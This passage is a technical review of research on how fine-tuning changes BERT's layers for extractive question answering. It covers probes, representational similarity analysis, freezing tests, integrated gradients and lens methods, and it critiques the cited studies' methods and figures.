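The answer has to differ from the other tokens along the direction *S*, and the difference must be large for the model to give the answer a high probability. PCA will show this difference if *S* accounts for enough of the variance. The fourth phase is therefore the best supported of the four, though finding it at layer 12 mostly confirms that the span head works as designed. It is less clear how early the answer begins to separate from the other tokens.

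Van Aken and colleagues present the two examples as representative and report the same phases in all three datasets, but they don't say how many examples they inspected or what share went through all four phases. The phases were often missing when the model's confidence in its answer was low. It would be easy to measure the average distance between the question tokens and each sentence at every layer for thousands of questions, and count how often the supporting fact is the nearest sentence. The pairwise probe does something similar for individual words. Its gains in the upper layers are compatible with a matching phase, but it doesn't test whether whole sentences move towards the question.

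Anyone can look for the phases in other examples with VisBERT, a web application that van Aken and colleagues released with public code. A user selects one of the three fine-tuned models, picks a stored example or enters a question and a passage, and moves a slider through the 12 or 24 layers. The tool colours the tokens of the question, the supporting facts, the predicted answer and the remaining text. It also shows, next to the slider, which phase the current layer is supposed to belong to, so users know what they are expected to find before they examine the tokens. The paper's own example shows two phases at once. In layer 10 of the SQuAD model, the question forms one cluster with the supporting fact, while the answer is already separate. Van Aken and colleagues allow for such overlap because BERT has access to the whole input at every layer and can perform several tasks in parallel.

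## What does fine-tuning change, and in which layers?

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in BERT, yet van Aken and colleagues obtained similar curves for most properties before and after it. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, looked for the changes directly. They fine-tuned BERT-base for SQuAD and, for comparison, for dependency parsing and for MNLI, in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another. Their SQuAD model reached 89.2 F1, slightly more than Devlin and colleagues had reported.

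### Grammar after training on SQuAD

Merchant and colleagues first ran edge probes on the eight labelling tasks from Tenney and colleagues. The table shows the F1 score for pre-trained BERT and how many points the SQuAD model and two baselines differ from it.

| Task | Pre-trained BERT | SQuAD model | Word embeddings only | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −1.52 | −8.99 | −13.61 |
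| Constituents | 84.35 | +0.08 | −12.88 | −24.13 |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | −2.49 | −15.57 | −18.19 |
| Entities | 96.19 | −0.96 | −6.56 | −9.97 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −2.90 | −13.57 | −15.04 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.84 | −5.82 | −6.15 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 84.61 | −0.40 | −6.56 | −12.21 |
| Relations | 79.50 | −0.37 | −20.68 | −40.53 |

The table follows the published version, in which random weights do worse than word embeddings on constituents, as they do on the other seven tasks. The preprint has the two baselines for constituents swapped. Voita and Titov had found that random weights did better than word embeddings for ELMo, but they kept ELMo's trained embeddings, whereas a randomly initialised BERT has none.

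Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves most linguistic information, and that its effects are comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, about 0.7 points either way. This is fair for five of the eight tasks, but the losses for part of speech, dependencies and semantic roles are two to four times as large as this variation. For dependencies, the gap to a perfect score grew by more than half, from 4.55 to 7.04 points. These three losses are small compared with those of the baselines, but fine-tuning probably did cause them.

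Every probe in the table received a learned mix of all the layers, so the table doesn't show which layers keep the information. If a property disappeared from layers 10 to 12, the probe could give more weight to layer 6 and score almost as well. Even in pre-trained BERT, the mix is more informative than the top layer. For relations between nouns, Tenney and colleagues' probe scored 82.0 with the mix and 78.3 with only layer 12 and the word embeddings. The top layers could therefore have lost much more information than the small differences in the table suggest.

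Fine-tuning could also make information harder to extract without lowering probe accuracy, if the probes needed more examples to find it. Merchant and colleagues checked this with Voita and Titov's description-length probes and found minimal differences for most tasks. The only significant difference was in the model fine-tuned for parsing, from which a probe learned dependencies faster.

### Losses near the top

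Probing layers individually can show where the losses occur. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovered parse-tree distances from the SQuAD model about as well as before fine-tuning, except for a small drop in the last layer. Like van Aken and colleagues, Merchant and colleagues attribute this drop to the last layer specialising in the task. They report similar results for edge probes on the last layer alone.

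Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, used linear probes, which are stricter, and asked them to detect damage to whole sentences. In one task, half the sentences had two neighbouring words swapped. In another, a random word had replaced a noun or verb, and in the third, two clauses had changed places. The probe received either the hidden state of the CLS token or the mean over all tokens. Training BERT-base on SQuAD changed its accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

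| Damage to detect | CLS, layers 0–6 | CLS, layers 7–12 | Mean, layers 0–6 | Mean, layers 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | −0.05 | −1.50 | −0.54 | −1.66 |
| Replaced word | −0.21 | −1.89 | −0.28 | −1.73 |
| Swapped clauses | +0.04 | +0.56 | −0.03 | +0.10 |

The losses are mostly in the upper half of the layers and average less than two points. Training on the sentiment of film reviews caused larger losses, with a drop of 4.63 points for swapped words in the upper half (CLS). Finding an answer span depends on word order more than judging sentiment does, which may be why SQuAD training preserved it better.

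Mosbach and colleagues warn that such differences don't necessarily mean BERT has gained or lost knowledge. When they trained it to judge whether sentences were grammatical, the probe for swapped words gained 4.73 points in the upper half of the layers when given the CLS token, but only 1.45 when given the mean of all tokens. Probably much of the information was already in the other tokens and training moved it into CLS. A drop may not mean that information was lost either, since it may still be there in nonlinear form.

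QNLI is the nearest substitute for SQuAD for a closer look at single layers. It is built from SQuAD questions, and the model decides whether a given sentence contains the answer. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on QNLI and five other tasks, then trained linear probes for parts of speech, short phrases and semantic tags. For most tasks, scores stayed at their pre-trained level up to layer 9 and then fell, with some of the largest drops after fine-tuning on QNLI. (They count 13 layers, including the embeddings, so their layer 9 may be layer 8 here.) QNLI requires a single yes-or-no decision from the CLS token, so keeping each word's grammar in the last layers is even less useful than in SQuAD, where any token might begin the answer.

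Durrani and colleagues also ranked the 9,984 coordinates of all 13 layers by how useful they were to a part-of-speech probe. A probe using only the least useful 5% still tagged 94.9% of words correctly in pre-trained BERT and 94.6% after fine-tuning on QNLI. Because the same information is repeated across so many coordinates, a probe that can use every layer will hardly be affected when some layers lose it.

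### Comparing whole layers

A probe measures only one property of the hidden states, so it can miss other changes. To measure change in general, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. RSA calculates how similar each token is to every other token in the original model, does the same in the fine-tuned model, and correlates the two sets of similarities. Subtracting the old hidden state of *detention* from the new one could be misleading, because training might rotate the whole space without altering any relation between tokens.

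For tokens *i* and *j* at layer *n*, let *K* be the cosine similarity of their hidden states in pre-trained BERT, and *K′* the same quantity in the fine-tuned model:

$$K_{ij} = \frac{h_i^n \cdot h_j^n}{\lVert h_i^n \rVert\, \lVert h_j^n \rVert}$$

The RSA score is the Pearson correlation between them over all pairs of tokens, where the bars denote means:

$$\mathrm{RSA}_n = \frac{\sum_{i<j} (K_{ij} - \bar K)(K'_{ij} - \bar K')}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} (K_{ij} - \bar K)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} (K'_{ij} - \bar K')^2}}$$

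Here is an example with three tokens and invented similarities, for two possible outcomes of fine-tuning:

| Pair | Pre-trained | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *detention*, *punishment* | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| *detention*, *countries* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| *punishment*, *countries* | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| RSA score | | 1.00 | −0.94 |

In outcome B, *detention* has moved away from the other two tokens, as an answer should before it reaches the span head, and the score drops sharply. In outcome A, every similarity has fallen by 0.1, but the score is still 1 because shifting every value equally does not change a correlation. A high score therefore means that the pattern of similarities has been preserved, even if the hidden states have moved.

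Merchant and colleagues used 5,000 tokens from Wikipedia sentences, which gives about 12.5 million pairs. RSA can pick up differences that don't affect a model's behaviour, so they pre-trained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy for every task and averaged the scores.

The SQuAD model stayed close to pre-trained BERT through layer 7 in the paper's numbering, and its similarity fell steeply after that. The paper's freezing test counts blocks from 0, and if the same numbering applies here, this is layer 8 when counting from 1. The MNLI model changed less, with a similarity score of 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. The parsing model departed from pre-trained BERT as early as layers 4 and 5 in the paper's numbering. Part of the pattern may come from the training procedure, since the error signal starts at the output and can weaken on its way down. But that would affect all three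 tasks, so it cannot by itself explain why parsing changed the middle layers much more than SQuAD did.

Newer studies also find most of the change near the output. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) compared BERT before and after fine-tuning using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of active features. Layer 3 was relatively unchanged, while layer 12 had specialised in the task, "largely discarding general linguistic features". That description is too strong for SQuAD, where fine-tuning lowered the probes' scores only a little. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used centred kernel alignment, a method related to RSA, on newer models such as Llama-3.2-1B. Across all its models and tasks, the largest changes came in roughly the last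 tenth of the layers. In a 12-layer network, that would be only the last one or two, so the changes from SQuAD training extend comparatively far back from BERT's output.

### Freezing layers and removing them

A layer can change a lot during fine-tuning without helping the model do the task, so Merchant and colleagues ran two more tests that measured task performance.

In the freezing test, the embeddings and the lowest *k* layers kept their pre-trained weights while the rest were fine-tuned. On SQuAD, performance dropped significantly when three or fewer layers were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning four layers, which hold about 28 million of BERT's 110 million weights, was apparently enough to avoid such a drop. Pre-trained BERT's first eight layers therefore already provide nearly everything that the upper layers need to find answers. Those eight layers still matter, since they process every input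 even when frozen. The small changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes to them may also help, because the upper layers may learn to compensate when the lower ones are fixed.

In the truncation test, BERT's upper blocks were removed, the output layer was attached to what remained, and this shorter network was fine-tuned. On SQuAD, five blocks came close to the full model's performance according to the paper's text, though a caption says this happened at layer 6. MNLI needed only three blocks, and parsing needed more than either task. Durrani and colleagues found a comparable result for QNLI, where BERT scored 91.1% with all its layers, 87.6% without the top six and 83.7% without the bottom six.

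Truncation shows how much depth the task requires, but not how the full model uses its layers. A five-block network has to relate the question to the passage and mark the answer by layer 5. In the twelve-block model, the hidden states at layer 5 still look much like those of pre-trained BERT, and most of the change comes later. Van Aken and colleagues find the question and supporting fact together in the third quarter of the layers, but that location may depend as much on where the span head is attached as on how difficult the matching is. Training can leave the lower layers mostly unchanged if there are enough blocks above them to perform the task.

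If five blocks are nearly enough for SQuAD, most of its questions need little processing, which is consistent with a simple word-overlap rule being able to answer many of them. The same tests might give quite different numbers on a dataset that requires facts from several documents.

### Why some distinctions grow and others shrink

RSA measures how much a layer has changed, but not what the change is for. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) examined the positions of labelled examples in the vector space. Zhou and Srikumar did not train on question answering, but one of their tasks was to sort questions into the same 50 types that van Aken and colleagues used.

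Their method, DirectProbe, groups examples with the same label into clusters whose convex hulls (the smallest convex regions that contain all their points) don't overlap. If there is one cluster per label, a linear classifier can separate the labels. If a label is split into several clusters, its examples are scattered among those of other labels. In the last layer of BERT-base, the 50 question types formed 162 clusters before BERT was fine-tuned to classify them and 51 afterwards, and a probe's accuracy rose from 85.24% to 90.36%. Pre-trained BERT's representation of question type can thus be improved considerably, and fine-tuning on SQuAD seems to have achieved some of that improvement in van Aken and colleagues' model.

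In Zhou and Srikumar's other four tasks, each label already formed a single cluster in BERT-base, so the labels were separable before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still pushed the clusters further apart. They then tested how fine-tuning on one task affects another. They probed for the function of prepositions, which has 40 labels, after fine-tuning on that task, on the closely related task of labelling a preposition's role, or on part-of-speech tagging. The distance in the table is from each label to its nearest neighbour.

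| Fine-tuned on | Labels that moved away | Labels that moved closer | Average change in distance | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.75 |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| Preposition role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24 |

A part-of-speech tagger gives all prepositions the same tag, so training moves their representations closer together and makes their functions harder to tell apart. A similar effect would explain the losses in the SQuAD model. The span head has to give low scores to all tokens outside the answer, verbs and articles alike, so keeping those tokens distinct in the last blocks does not improve its predictions. By the same reasoning, differences that help identify the answer should grow. This explanation of the SQuAD model is an extrapolation, since Zhou and Srikumar did not include a span-extraction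 task.

Even the upper layers keep much of their earlier arrangement of labels after fine-tuning. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distances between all pairs of labels before and after fine-tuning, and the correlation between the two sets of distances stayed above 0.5 in the higher layers of BERT-base. They describe the change as slight. That understates it if the correlation was only a little above 0.5, but the new arrangement clearly builds on the old one.

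### A ranking test that needs no training

*A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension* provides the most direct evidence that differences relevant to the answer grow. Its tests compare BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on Natural Questions, and they use the dataset's own questions and passages. They cover five abilities:

| Ability | What has to match | Example |
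|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | a question word and its synonym in the passage | *political system*, *form of government* |
| Abbreviations | a short form and its full form | *rbc*, *red blood cells* |
| Coreference | something named in the question and a pronoun in the answer's sentence | *Locked Out of Heaven*, *it* |
| Answer type | *who*, *when* or *where* and a suitable answer | *when*, *September 22, 2017* |
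| Boundary | the start and end of the answer | scores for each position |

The first four tests rank the correct partner against the other words in the passage, as described above. For example *j*, let $m_j$ be the number of words in the passage, $s_{ji}$ the similarity between the question word and passage word *i*, and $s_j^{+}$ its similarity to the correct partner. The score for a layer is

$$\mathrm{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} \mathbb{1}\left[s_{ji} < s_j^{+}\right]}{\sum_j m_j}$$

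where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and as 0 otherwise. Suppose that the question asks when a film was released, the passage is "It came out in cinemas on Friday", and one layer gives these invented similarities to *when*:

| Model | it | came | out | in | cinemas | on | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 | **0.40** |
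| Fine-tuned | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.65 | **0.60** |

Before fine-tuning, *Friday* ranks ahead of three of the passage's seven words, for a score of 3/7, or 43%. Afterwards it ranks ahead of five, for a score of 71%. The score cannot reach 100%, because the printed formula divides by the length of the whole passage, including *Friday* itself. Longer passages also count for more in the overall score. If the test set also contained a 93-word passage in which the partner ranked ahead of 90 words in both models, the overall score would rise only from 93% to 95%, despite the large improvement on the short passage.

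Only the boundary test involves training, so a better score on the other tests cannot come from what a classifier has memorised. The boundary test uses 10,000 training examples and the scores a model outputs for each position, so it resembles an ordinary probe.

The two models hardly differed on synonyms and abbreviations in any layer. On coreference, answer type and boundaries, the fine-tuned model scored higher after layer 5. RSA shows the SQuAD model departing from pre-trained BERT a few layers later, but it uses a different dataset and measure. A change that affects only question words and their partners could raise the ranking score long before it shows up in a correlation over millions of token pairs.

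The paper reports its layer scores only in charts and doesn't report how much they vary between training runs. One of its other numbers must be wrong. For short answers, it lists pre-trained BERT's precision (the share of predicted answers that are correct) as 4.16, its recall (the share of correct answers that the system finds) as 3.81, and its F1 score as 4.57. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it always lies between them, and the printed values give 3.98. The error doesn't affect the comparison of layers, and the fine-tuned model scores far higher anyway, at 43.25.

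More seriously, the gains have other possible explanations. In the answer-type examples, the correct partner of *when* is the answer itself. If fine-tuning draws the answer towards the question for any reason, the score rises even if the model has not represented the type of answer. The coreference test has a similar weakness, because the pronoun always comes from the sentence that contains the answer. If fine-tuning moves that whole sentence closer to the question, as it seems to in the plots of van Aken and colleagues, the pronoun would outrank the words of all other sentences even if the model had not linked it to the thing it refers to. Ranking the pronoun only against other words in its own sentence would remove this advantage.

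### Does fine-tuning improve coreference?

The two main studies' results on coreference seem to conflict. Merchant and colleagues' edge-probe score fell by 0.84 points after BERT was fine-tuned on SQuAD, while the pairwise probe's score improved after fine-tuning on Natural Questions. One plausible reason is that the edge probes use OntoNotes sentences, which come without a question, so they would not detect an improvement that appears only when BERT has a question to answer.

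Merchant and colleagues found that the effects of fine-tuning depend on the input. When they repeated RSA with questions and passages from SQuAD instead of Wikipedia sentences, the fine-tuned model differed much more from pre-trained BERT, again mainly in the upper layers. The results did not differ significantly between questions from the training data and questions from the development set, which the model had not seen. Merchant and colleagues describe the Wikipedia sentences as out of domain, but SQuAD's passages are themselves Wikipedia paragraphs, so neither topic nor style can account for much of the gap. The single sentences do, however, lack a question. Merchant and colleagues saw similar trends when the input was a SQuAD question without its passage, which suggests that the larger difference doesn't require the two-segment format either.

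This makes the explanation credible, but neither study tested it for coreference. RSA shows that hidden states change more on SQuAD input, but the extra change might have nothing to do with pronouns. The two studies are also hard to compare because they used different fine-tuning datasets, and one read a mix of all layers while the other read each layer separately. The ranking score may also reflect the position of the answer's sentence.

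There is also evidence that the choice of text is not the only factor. On OntoNotes, Ray Choudhury and colleagues' best model improved far more on pairs that refer to the same thing than its overall accuracy suggested. Merchant and colleagues' F1 score pools all pairs, so it might not show such a gain. However, Ray Choudhury and colleagues' model did slightly worse on pairs that refer to different things, so its probe may just have predicted a match more often.

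A direct test would need coreference labels for SQuAD passages. One could then train the same edge probe on each layer of pre-trained and fine-tuned BERT, running every passage once with its question and once without. If fine-tuning improved the probe's results only when the question was present, and did so for both positive and negative pairs, the difference in input would explain the conflict. If it improved them equally with and without the question, the cause would have to be the scoring or the choice of layers.

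## At which layer is the answer found, and do the layers reveal a wrong one?

Fine-tuning on SQuAD mostly changes BERT's upper layers, but that doesn't show at which layer the answer is found. In *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly the prediction depends on each passage word's vector at each encoder block. They fine-tuned BERT-base separately on SQuAD, where it reached 88.73 F1, and on DuoRC, a set of questions about film plots with passages of about 500 words, where it reached 54.80.

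### Integrated gradients, block by block

The gradient of the answer's probability with respect to a hidden state shows how a tiny change to that state would affect the probability. The gradient can be misleading when the model is already certain. For example, a toy model might have one input *x* and the output σ(*x*), the sigmoid. At *x* = 4 the output is 0.982 and the gradient is only 0.018, so *x* looks unimportant, although raising it from 0 to 4 increased the output from 0.5 to 0.982. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline to the actual input and multiplying the average by the distance between them. In the toy model, with a baseline of 0, this gives 0.482, the full increase.

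Ramnath and colleagues apply this to each block in turn. They treat everything below the block as a black box that supplies vectors, and everything from there to the prediction as one function $f_l$. Let *h* be the vectors of all passage words at that depth and $\tilde h$ the baseline, in which every vector is zero. With 50 steps along the path, the result for word *i* is

$$\mathrm{IG}_l(i) = (h_i - \tilde h_i) \odot \frac{1}{50} \sum_{k=1}^{50} \frac{\partial f_l\big(\tilde h + \tfrac{k}{50}(h - \tilde h)\big)}{\partial h_i}, \qquad I_l(i) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{IG}_l(i) \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \mathrm{IG}_l(j) \rVert}$$

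where ⊙ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. In the toy model, 50 steps give 0.473 instead of 0.482, which is close enough for ranking words. The second formula turns each word's 768 values into one length and scales the lengths so that they add up to 1 over the passage.

For each block, Ramnath and colleagues took the five words with the highest importance and calculated what percentage belonged to the answer, what percentage also occurred in the question, and what percentage stood within a window of five words around the answer:

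| Block | SQuAD: answer | SQuAD: question words | SQuAD: nearby words | DuoRC: answer | DuoRC: question words | DuoRC: nearby words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 22.9 | 9.5 | 35.1 | 17.9 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 29.9 | 22.4 | 11.7 | 38.3 | 19.6 | 30.1 |
| 6 | 30.8 | 14.7 | 11.6 | 36.3 | 16.2 | 28.0 |
| 8 | 32.4 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 41.2 | 10.6 | 31.1 |
| 9 | 30.8 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 40.4 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
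| 11 | 34.3 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 43.9 | 5.6 | 15.9 |
| 12 | 34.6 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 44.4 | 6.0 | 33.7 |

The paper numbers blocks from 0, so its layer 0 is block 1 here. The vectors are a block's inputs in the paper's text but its outputs in the printed algorithm, so the rows could refer to layers 0 to 11 or to layers 1 to 12.

Ramnath and colleagues conclude that BERT focuses first on the part of the passage that contains the question's words, then on the answer and the words around it. In one of their examples, the question asks why the football club Polonia was relegated, and the answer is "disastrous financial situation". They show the first three and last three blocks. *Disastrous* and *situation* score highly in all six, while *Polonia*, *relegated* and *because* score highly only in the first three.

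The changes are modest. On SQuAD, the average number of answer words among the five rises from 1.35 to 1.73, while the number of question words falls from 1.15 to 0.60. The answer's length partly limits its share, since a one-word answer such as "detention" can fill only one of the five places. On DuoRC, the importance of nearby words halves between blocks 8 and 11 and then doubles in block 12, whereas Ramnath and colleagues suggest that it grows steadily on both datasets.

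Integrated gradients calculate importance for the final prediction, which the lower layers don't yet contain, so the 27% in the first block doesn't mean that BERT has found the answer there. At the input, the vector of *detention* contains nothing about the question. It is important because the span head computes the word's score at that position, and the residual connections carry its vector up to the head.

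Ramnath and colleagues also compared the blocks' importance distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows the more they differ. When they kept only each block's two most important words, the divergence between blocks on SQuAD ranged from 0.08 to 0.72. When they removed those two words instead, it never exceeded 0.26. They infer that a block's role lies in its few most important words. However, the comparison favours that result, because two distributions with only two words each differ greatly whenever their words differ.

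### "Eight" and "four"

One SQuAD question asks how many Super Bowl appearances the Broncos have made. According to the passage, they are one of four teams that have made eight. Ramnath and colleagues plotted the hidden states of this example with t-SNE, which tries to keep each point near its closest neighbours. In their layer 0, numbers are close together, as are team names. In their layer 4, question, answer and surrounding words mix, and by layer 9 the answer *eight* has separated from most other words. But *four* stays next to it in all twelve plots, and the researchers could not find the layer at which BERT distinguishes the two.

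Ramnath and colleagues then examined all questions that ask *how many* or *how much*, 799 in SQuAD and 310 in DuoRC. On SQuAD, the share of the passage's numbers that reached the top five rose from 5.6% in the first block to 17.7% in the eleventh, then dipped to 15.5% in the twelfth. On DuoRC it rose from 12.9% to 22.6%. They had expected BERT to deal with rival numbers early. BERT still answered 87.35% of these SQuAD questions exactly right, compared with the 80.8% that Devlin and colleagues report for BERT-base on all SQuAD questions. It was also more confident on questions with several numbers in the passage (86.5%) than on questions that didn't ask for a number (80.4%).

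Much of the puzzle comes from how importance is measured. The correct answer is a number, and Ramnath and colleagues don't mention excluding it, so some of the increase may come from the answer's own growing importance. The importance score is also the length of a vector of gradients, so it doesn't show the direction of a word's effect. If raising the score of *four* would lower the probability of *eight*, then *four* matters to the prediction as a competing answer. A model that compares the candidates in its last blocks and correctly rejects *four* should therefore depend on both numbers there.

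The plots also don't show that BERT nearly confused *eight* with *four*. Suppose that both words' final hidden states have length 20, and that the state for *eight* equals the state for *four* plus a vector of length 4 in the direction of the start vector *S*, which has length 2. Their cosine similarity is then 0.98, so a plot would put them side by side. But their start scores differ by 2 × 4 = 8, which makes *eight* about 3,000 times as probable as *four* to be the start of the answer. Computing both start scores at each layer could show where this difference appears, which t-SNE cannot do.

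### Early matching and late supporting facts

Ramnath and colleagues report that the question and passage interact mainly in the first blocks. Van Aken and colleagues' probe for supporting facts scores highest near the last layer, and their plots show the question being matched with the sentence in the layers between. These results need not conflict, because the methods measure different things.

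A probe tests whether a classifier can read a property from one layer's vectors, regardless of how later blocks use them. Integrated gradients measure how much the prediction depends on the vector at one position, after all the later blocks have processed it. Suppose that in block 3 the vector of the first *detention* picks up the information that its sentence, like the question, mentions the UK and Ireland. Below that block, the prediction depends on the vectors of *UK* and *Ireland*. Above it, the vector of *detention* also contains this information, so the other two words become less important. Later blocks can then combine the copied information with more evidence, which makes it easier for a probe to recognise the sentence as relevant. The same process would therefore make question words lose importance early and the supporting-fact score peak late.

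The early interaction is also less certain than it appears from the numbers, because Ramnath and colleagues calculated importance only for words in the passage. Their "question words" are passage words that also occur in the question. *Polonia* in the passage may be important because BERT is comparing it with *Polonia* in the question, or only because it establishes what the passage is about. Importance scores for the question's own tokens would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

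The plots are harder to reconcile. In Ramnath and colleagues' plot, question words move away from the answer and the words around it in later layers, but in the VisBERT example the question still clusters with the supporting fact at layer 10. This difference may be due to chance, since each plot shows only one example and the plotting methods differ.

### Applying the span head to a lower layer

A more direct way to find the layer at which BERT has the answer is to apply its span head to earlier layers. The vectors *S* and *E* have the same length as the hidden states at every layer, so they can score the tokens at layer *n* as $S \cdot h_i^n$ and $E \cdot h_i^n$. This is equivalent to deleting every block above layer *n* and changing nothing else. In models that generate text, this operation is called the logit lens and uses the matrix that converts final hidden states into scores for the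 next word. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) traces it to a writer called nostalgebraist, who found in 2020 that GPT-2's predictions approached the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer.

The output layer was trained only on the last layer's vectors, so it may fail on a lower layer that already marks the answer in another way. Suppose hidden states are two-dimensional, the start vector *S* is (1, 0), and layer 8 has (0, 3) for the answer and (0, 0) for every other token. All the start scores are then 0, so the output layer cannot distinguish the answer from the other tokens. A new probe trained on layer 8 could learn the direction (0, 1) and find the answer every time. Applying the output layer to a lower layer therefore tests whether the answer is already in the form the model uses at the end, while a new linear probe tests whether it is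 there in any linear form.

The tuned lens is a compromise. It first passes the hidden state through a learned linear translator with a matrix $A_n$ and a constant vector $b_n$, then applies the original output layer. For language models this corrects a bias: in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the plain logit lens systematically favoured some words until the very end of the network. For a span head, however, a translator would add very little:

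$$S \cdot (A_n h_i^n + b_n) = (A_n^\top S) \cdot h_i^n + S \cdot b_n$$

The last term is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax, which leaves an ordinary linear probe with the weights $A_n^\top S$. The tuned lens differs from an answer probe in its training target, which is the model's final prediction rather than the correct answer. When BERT's final prediction is wrong, only the tuned lens is supposed to match it.

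BERT also has an output layer from pre-training that predicts masked words. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, applied it to every layer, using unmasked text as input. In most layers of BERT-base, it recovered more than 80% of the input words, although it was trained only on the final layer. After fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to the original dataset, only the last few layers gave different results. This fits the other evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes the top of the network. It also shows that the choice of output layer matters, because this one can be used to identify the word at each position but not to determine whether that word answers the question.

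*Controlling Risk of Web Question Answering* (2019) comes closest to reading the answer from each layer. It trains a probe for every layer of BERT, consisting of a new start vector and end vector. The probes use the same loss as the span head, and the rest of the model stays unchanged. Heatmaps show the results for three examples from a Chinese search engine's dataset. In the example that BERT answers correctly, one position stands out from the bottom layer to the top. In the two it answers incorrectly, several positions stand out, and the pattern varies between layers. The paper uses the probes to predict errors and doesn't report their F1 scores by layer, so it doesn't show at which layer they begin to answer most SQuAD questions correctly.

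Scores do exist for a related experiment. *Exploring BERT Parameter Efficiency on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset v2.0* (2020) kept the lower blocks of BERT-base at their pre-trained weights and trained the rest on SQuAD 2.0. The output layer and all layer normalisations remained trainable throughout:

| Top blocks trained | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.1 | 53.1 |
| 1 | 62.8 | 65.9 |
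| 3 | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| 6 | 72.3 | 75.2 |
| 12 | 73.3 | 76.3 |

About half the test questions have no answer, so a system that never answers would score about 50. The first row is only slightly higher, which means that a new linear span head can't find many answers in layer 12 of pre-trained BERT, even with retuned layer normalisations. Training one block adds 12.8 points. The blocks therefore have to learn to mark the answer in a form the head can read. However, these scores always come from the top of a twelve-block network, so they don't show where the answer appears within a normally fine-tuned one.

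Early-exit models also make predictions from intermediate layers, and they save computation by stopping as soon as a prediction is sufficiently confident. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024) reports that on some classification tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same, BERT matched the full model's result while using less than a sixth of its layers for nearly every input. But an uninformed guess between two labels often agrees with the final output, which is much less likely when a span head chooses among hundreds of positions.

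Early-exit methods developed for question answering also differ from reading answers off the layers of an already fine-tuned BERT. *Don't Read Too Much into It* (2020) trains every layer to estimate whether a passage contains the answer, which is easier than locating it. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) includes SQuAD, but trains its exit classifier to predict whether an intermediate layer agrees with the top one, even if the top one is wrong. *ACL* (2026), which uses a classifier at every layer of BERT, found that intermediate layers did better when the classifier had its own self-attention step. Some of the score therefore comes from the exit classifier, just as some of an edge probe's score may come from the probe. The truncation test has a similar limitation, because it retrains each shortened network.

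For a BERT with ordinary fine-tuning, the best available estimate is therefore a range. In the boundary test of *A Pairwise Probe*, the fine-tuned model outperforms the pre-trained one after layer 5, and by layer 10 the answer is separated from the other tokens in the plotted examples. Applying both the original span head and a new linear one to each frozen layer would narrow the range. If the new head found most answers at layer 7 and the original head only at layer 11, the blocks in between would mainly be converting the answer into the form the span head needs.

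Later work on larger models suggests that when a question requires several steps, the answers to those steps are found at more than one layer. In the models tested in *Optimizing Multi-Hop Document Retrieval Through Intermediate Representations* (2025), the logit lens showed the answer to an intermediate step in earlier layers than the final answer. But *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked word at a middle layer such as layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the ranking.

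### Two kinds of failure

Van Aken and colleagues describe two patterns in their plots of wrongly answered questions. When BERT is fairly confident, the tokens go through the same four phases as for a correct answer, but around the wrong candidate. In their example, BERT matches the question to the wrong sentence in an early layer and later extracts "lectures" from it, while the true supporting fact never separates clearly from the other text. When confidence is low, the phases don't appear. Most tokens stay in a single cluster, and sometimes the grouping by topic from the first phase persists into late layers.

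Van Aken and colleagues conclude that errors are recognisable even in early layers. Errors of the first pattern are recognisable only to someone who already knows the answer, because a question matched to the wrong sentence looks the same as one matched to the right sentence. The second pattern could serve as a warning, but the span head's probabilities already show low confidence.

They also give no error rates, and a warning is useful only if it is rare among correct answers. At 80.8% exact match, 1,000 questions produce about 192 wrong answers and 808 right ones. If the single cluster appeared in 40% of the wrong cases and 5% of the right ones, about two thirds of the warnings would be justified (77 of 117). If it appeared in 15% of the right ones instead, 39% would be justified (77 of 198).

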